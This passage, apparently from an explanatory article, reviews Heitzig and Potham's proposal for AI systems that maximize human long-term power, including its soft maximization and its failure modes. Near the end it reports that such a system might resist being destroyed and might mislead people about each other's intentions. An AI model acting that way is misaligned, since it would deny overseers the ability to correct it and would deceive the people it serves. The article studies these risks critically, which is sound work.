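where the sum covers all the people and ξ, a positive number unrelated to the error in an indicator, sets how much the system dislikes inequality. Suppose ξ is 3 and everyone starts with one bit. If one person loses her only choice and falls to zero, no gain to seven others can make up for it. Gains to eight others can, but if they share the gains equally, each must rise above two bits, the equivalent of more than four certain options. To protect one person in a town of 100 against any gain to the other 99, ξ would have to be at least 6.6. Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong protection may seem extreme. They also add up power over time in a way that penalizes periods of low power and uncertainty about the future.

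The system maximizes the result only softly, choosing each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects after the action and β sets how strongly it prefers higher values. If β is 3, an action worth one bit more than another is eight times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximization because the system's model will contain errors and the measure will miss some aspects of power.

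This protects against small errors much better than against large ones. If the system overestimates the value of one action by ten bits, that action becomes 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as likely as it should be relative to the others. A quantilizer with q at 10 per cent could make it at most ten times as likely as ordinary behaviour would.

Large errors are possible because the system has to predict what people would do if they had goals they may not have. Heitzig and Potham assume that designers supply a model of human behaviour for this. In one of their examples, a person chooses from a menu of k options and picks the one she wants with probability

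e^b / (e^b + k − 1),

where b measures how reliably she chooses. A longer menu offers more goals but also makes mistakes more likely, so her power is highest when k is about e^b − 1.

Suppose her true b is 3, which means she would choose correctly between two options about 95 per cent of the time. The best menu has 19 options and gives her 2.4 bits of power. If the system overestimates b as 5, it will offer her 147 options and record her power as 5.2 bits. But she will usually pick the wrong option, and her power will actually fall to 1.1 bits, less than half of what the best menu gives her.

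The list of possible goals can also distort the measure. Heitzig and Potham note that some goals come in many more variations than others. If the list divides "study" into 16 nearly identical courses, a woman who can take any of them has four bits, while a woman who can choose between a job, a course and caring for her father has about 1.6. An optimizer could then raise its score by adding trivial options. Deciding which differences matter requires judging what people have reason to value, and Heitzig and Potham hoped to keep that judgement out of the system.

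The researchers analyse small theoretical examples and leave tests with real people for later. In these examples, the system often behaves well. If people give a wrong order 10 per cent of the time, it may ask for confirmation once before acting. It would usually let people pause it but often stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. The researchers also suspect that it might mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs made cooperation easier. Resisting destruction and misleading people would both make it harder for people to correct the system if its model of them was wrong.

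Heitzig and Potham mention a more modest use of their measure, as a constraint. A ministry could bar an AI system from raising employment through any action that its model predicts would reduce people's long-term power. This would rule out ending carers' allowances, provided the model predicted what carers would lose. But the system would still search for ways to raise employment, and the constraint would allow any policy whose harm the model failed to predict.
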